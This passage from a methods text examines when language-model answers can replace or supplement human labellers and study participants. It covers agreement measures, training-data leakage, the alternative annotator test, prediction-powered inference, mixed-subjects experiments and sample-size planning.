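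Cohen's kappa, a stricter measure of agreement, wouldn't reveal the problem. It is 0.89 here, and the usual scale calls anything above 0.8 "almost perfect". In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), human experts who checked chatbots' answers against reference answers agreed with each other at 0.80.

Han and colleagues prefer kappa to correlation because a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low can correlate almost perfectly with people and still seldom give the same mark. Of the 54 models they tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average scores, but only 27 also passed a test based on kappa. Yet the harsh judge would compare A and B correctly because its errors cancel, while the model with a kappa of 0.89 gets the comparison wrong because all its errors are on one side of the comparison.

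### Using a model's answers directly

The two conditions for substitution introduced earlier come from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024). The study must not have leaked into the model's training data, and the model's errors must not distort the estimate.

Leakage is hard to rule out because companies seldom publish their training data. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress and asked it to complete them. It completed 344 of them word for word. Telling it to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction only reduced the number to 330. A model may also benefit from a text it can't recite, so its failure to complete a text doesn't prove that the text was absent from its training data.

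Researchers can avoid leakage by using an open model released before the study's materials were written, or materials that were never public. They can also list every explanation their conclusion should cover and choose at random which ones to test on people. Explanations the model has seen will then be about as common in the test as in the whole list. The measured accuracy therefore applies to the whole list, but not to explanations outside it.

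The condition on errors is harder to check, since even small errors can distort a comparison. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts for each model, and then related the labels to share prices. Changing the prompt or the model changed the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction. All the prompts were reasonable, so a researcher without human labels could not have known which estimate to believe. An unscrupulous researcher could have reported only the estimate they preferred.

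### The alternative annotator test

For labelling tasks, Calderon and colleagues offer a yes-or-no test of whether a model can take the place of another human labeller. It works like this:

1. Have at least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 chosen at random, and have the model label them too.
2. Set one person aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining people who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person set aside.
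3. Count how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, *ε*, for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

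Calderon and colleagues suggest an *ε* of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 snippets, the model fits the remaining people better on 12, the person set aside fits better on 18, and they tie on 70. The model then does at least as well on 82% and the person on 88%. With a standard error of about 5.5 points, that six-point gap is significantly smaller than the 20 points allowed for an expert but not the 10 allowed for a crowd worker, so the same data would give the model a win against an expert but not against a crowd worker.

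Passing the test supports using the model to label more items of the same kind, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did with feature descriptions. But the model's errors could still distort a comparison between kinds of items, such as programming and poetry features. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test for each domain. In their trial, every model that could process images passed on the colors of skin lesions but had trouble with the shapes.

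A pass can also be misleading when most of the labels are the same. Human raters gave 89% of a set of news summaries the top mark for factual consistency. Mistral 7B passed on this quality because it gave the top mark about as often, though its scores across all the rated qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Like the grammar checkers in the first section, a model can do well on such a set without being able to find the bad cases. Giving more weight to the rarer labels reduces the problem.

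The test is unsuitable when people are the object of study. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when answers are categories, the ideal model under this test would always give the majority's answer. A study using that model would find that explanation A helped all 100 readers, even if 40 of them said it didn't.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for studies in which different people label different items. The researchers measure agreement within random panels of three people, then replace one member of each panel with the model and measure agreement again. The model passes if the researchers can be confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on a kappa-like scale, because a model answering at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1.

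The test covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. On a photo-labelling task where the true labels were known, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. No model passed with the default prompt on a dataset about persuasion, which is evidence against using models to simulate judges of persuasive arguments. Adding a model to a panel on that dataset cut the panel's agreement from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18.

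In 49 of the 71 passes, the panel agreed more after the model joined it. Higher agreement is good if researchers want one good label per item, but not if they want to know how much people disagree. For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues offer a version of the test that also fails models that raise agreement too much. They also suggest testing each demographic group separately, because a model that follows the larger group can pass while misrepresenting the smaller one.

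People usually label a random selection of items in such tests. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead draws 20 random sets of items and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them over all items. People then label that set. This reduced the average error by 18.7% when estimating how well a judge agrees with people, but the method assumes that a set typical of agreement between models is also typical of agreement with people. The estimate may also be biased, so random selection is safer when researchers want to use the same labels to correct a result.

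### Prediction-powered inference

After testing a model, researchers often discard the human answers and rely on the model alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to this habit and would keep the human answers as the main data. *Prediction-powered inference*, a form of the statistical calibration described earlier, does the same. For an average, the formula is

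estimate = average of *N* model answers + average of (human answer − model answer) on *n* other cases.

Suppose a large group of users would respond to explanation A as the 100 readers did. The model predicts that 70% of them would find it helpful. On cases that people have also answered, the human answers average about 10 points below the model's, so the corrected estimate is about 60%. The corrected estimate is right on average, however biased the model is. If *μ* is the true human average and *m* is the model's average, the estimate's expected value is *m* + (*μ* − *m*) = *μ*.

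With 100 human answers and a very large number of model answers, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the human answers alone. The combined estimate is more precise because the differences between people's answers and the model's vary less than people's answers do.

If the model is poor, however, those differences may vary more than the human answers, and the correction makes the estimate less precise. Researchers can prevent this by giving the model a weight, *λ*:

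estimate = average human answer + *λ* × (model's average on the *N* cases − model's average on the *n* cases).

A weight of 1 gives the original formula and a weight of 0 ignores the model. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the human answers, *τ* that of the model's answers, and *ρ* the correlation between them. The variance of the estimate is

(*σ*² − 2*λρστ* + *λ*²*τ*²) / *n* + *λ*²*τ*² / *N*.

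It is smallest when *λ* = *ρ*(*σ*/*τ*) × *N*/(*N* + *n*), which gives

variance = (*σ*²/*n*) × [1 − *ρ*²*N*/(*N* + *n*)].

The first factor is the variance with human answers alone, and the square brackets show how much the model's answers reduce it. When *N* is very large, adding the model's answers multiplies the effective number of human answers by 1/(1 − *ρ*²). With a correlation of 0.36, 100 people then give as precise an estimate as about 115 would alone, and with a correlation of 0.8, as precise as about 280. If there are only as many model answers as human ones, these figures fall to 107 and 147.

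A model with the right average doesn't improve the estimate if its answers don't predict which people will answer "yes". On the eight questions where every simulated Singaporean gave the same answer, the model's answers could not have improved the estimate. But a model that adds a point to every rating is as useful as one that doesn't, because the correction removes the extra point.

In behavioral studies, Jessica Hullman reports that simulated answers increase the effective sample size by at most about 15%, even when they far outnumber human answers. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between simulated and human answers. The gain is small partly because people's behavior is noisy, which is usually less of a problem with text labels. The table applies the formula to correlations from earlier sections, assuming an unlimited supply of model answers.

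| Human task | Correlation with model | Human answers needed to match 200 without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Judging debates about COVID-19 (GPT-4o) | 0.24 | 189 |
| Behavioral studies with a 15% gain | 0.36 | 174 |
| Rating feature descriptions (fuzzing scores) | 0.69 | 105 |
| Finding the intruder among snippets (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.83 | 62 |

These figures are rough because the debate correlation is inferred from the judges' accuracy and how often they agreed, and the fuzzing correlation is based on ranks. But the difference between the top and bottom rows is large enough to matter. Adding GPT-4o to the debate study would have saved about one human verdict in 18, while adding Claude to the intruder task would have saved more than two thirds of the human work.

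Ludwig and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on bills that trained people had sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills, gave the estimator human labels for only 250 of them, and estimated how topic was related to facts about the sponsors, such as party. Uncorrected model labels often gave biased estimates. With the correction, the bias nearly disappeared and the 95% confidence intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time. The corrected estimates also had smaller average errors than those based on the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 labels.

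The method assumes that the cases with human answers are a random sample of the population the researcher wants to describe, or that the researcher knows each case's chance of being selected. The same model and prompt must be used for the cases with human answers and the cases without them. The model must not have been trained on the human answers used for the correction, or its errors will look smaller than they are on new cases. The result is an estimate of what people would say, so if people mistake long explanations for good ones, the corrected estimate will include that mistake.

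A conventional algorithm trained on human data can also make the predictions. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures a language model's value by its *equivalent sample size*, the number of human examples such an algorithm would need to predict equally well. If a few hundred examples are enough, researchers who already have them could use the algorithm instead.

### Experiments that mix people and models

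In an experiment, researchers have to correct each condition separately. In the opening example, the model's answers are 10 points too high for A and correct for B, so its average error is 5 points. Subtracting 5 from both results would give 65 for A and 60 for B, and A would still score higher. Subtracting 10 from A alone restores the human result of 60 for A and 65 for B.

Van Loon and Kanopka propose a *mixed-subjects design*, in which only some participants supply human answers. They derive several ways to combine those answers with a model's predictions, including one that weights the predictions differently in each condition. Under stated assumptions, their estimates of the treatment effect are unbiased even in small samples. They also provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between human answers and predictions.

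By the sample-size rule given earlier, an experiment needs about 1,500 people per explanation to detect the five-point difference between A and B. A gain of 15% would reduce this to about 1,300, and a correlation of 0.8 in both groups to about 540. The reduction is worthwhile, but a study with a typical behavioral outcome would still be large.

For these assumptions to hold, researchers should assign explanations at random and choose at random whose answers to collect. The people they only simulate must come from the same population as the people they ask. If the human participants are crowd workers and the simulated ones are based on census records, the correction measured on the crowd workers may be wrong for the simulated participants. A model's predictions also can't correct for human participants dropping out of one condition more than the other.

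### Deciding how many people to recruit

Kim treats the number of human ratings as something to calculate before a study begins. A model first rates all the items, and people then rate a random subset. If *N* now counts every item, including those people rate, the number of human ratings needed is

*n* = *N*(1 − *ρ*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *ρ*²),

where *n*\* is the number that would be enough without a model. Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings and *ρ*² is 0.7. If the model rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough. If it rates 400, the study needs 93. No number of model ratings can reduce the figure below *n*\*(1 − *ρ*²), which is 60 here.

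These calculations depend on an estimate of *ρ*², usually from a small pilot. If the true value were 0.4, the 65 ratings would be worth only about 106, little more than half the target. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of values. The method also treats human ratings as the standard, so it can't correct unreliable ones.

Researchers can reduce the number of human ratings a little further by asking people to rate more of the items on which the model is less reliable. Kim cites a study of empathy in conversation in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. Kim's own example has two groups of 500 items, with a *ρ*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching 200 human ratings takes at least 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101.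 The savings reach 12.9% when the groups differ greatly but barely exceed 2% when they differ moderately, so a simple random sample is often good enough.

### Piloting on a model

In a pilot, researchers use a model to decide what to test on people and base their conclusions only on the human answers. The model therefore doesn't have to meet the conditions for replacing human subjects.

Models are useful for finding faults in a study's materials. If several models misread an instruction, the researcher should probably rewrite it. People may still misread an instruction that the models get right, because people often skim.

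Using a simulated pilot to choose among explanations is riskier. Hullman and colleagues report that when Cui, Li and Zhou repeated published experiments with language models, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people became significant, depending on the model. If only two of ten proposed explanations helped, a pilot with that error rate and GPT-4's 76% success rate on real main effects would flag about eight, of which fewer than two would be real improvements. Statistical significance in a simulated pilot is therefore a poor way to choose. Ranking explanations by predicted effect is more useful because predicted effects have correlated well with real ones, but researchers should keep several candidates when the predicted differences are small.

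Researchers should also include a few randomly chosen rejected candidates in the human study. Otherwise they can't tell how many good candidates the screening discarded. That number is also unknown for Liu and colleagues' manipulated debates. Researchers should base sample-size calculations on the spread of answers in earlier human studies, since simulated answers usually vary too little.

Hullman also suggests using language models to invent data for testing an analysis. A researcher could ask for a dataset in which an explanation raises novices' accuracy by eight points and experts' by two, with 30 people in each group and a realistic amount of noise. Running the planned analysis on many such datasets would show how often it detects that novices gain more. The model doesn't need to resemble people for this, because the researcher chooses the effects and the noise.
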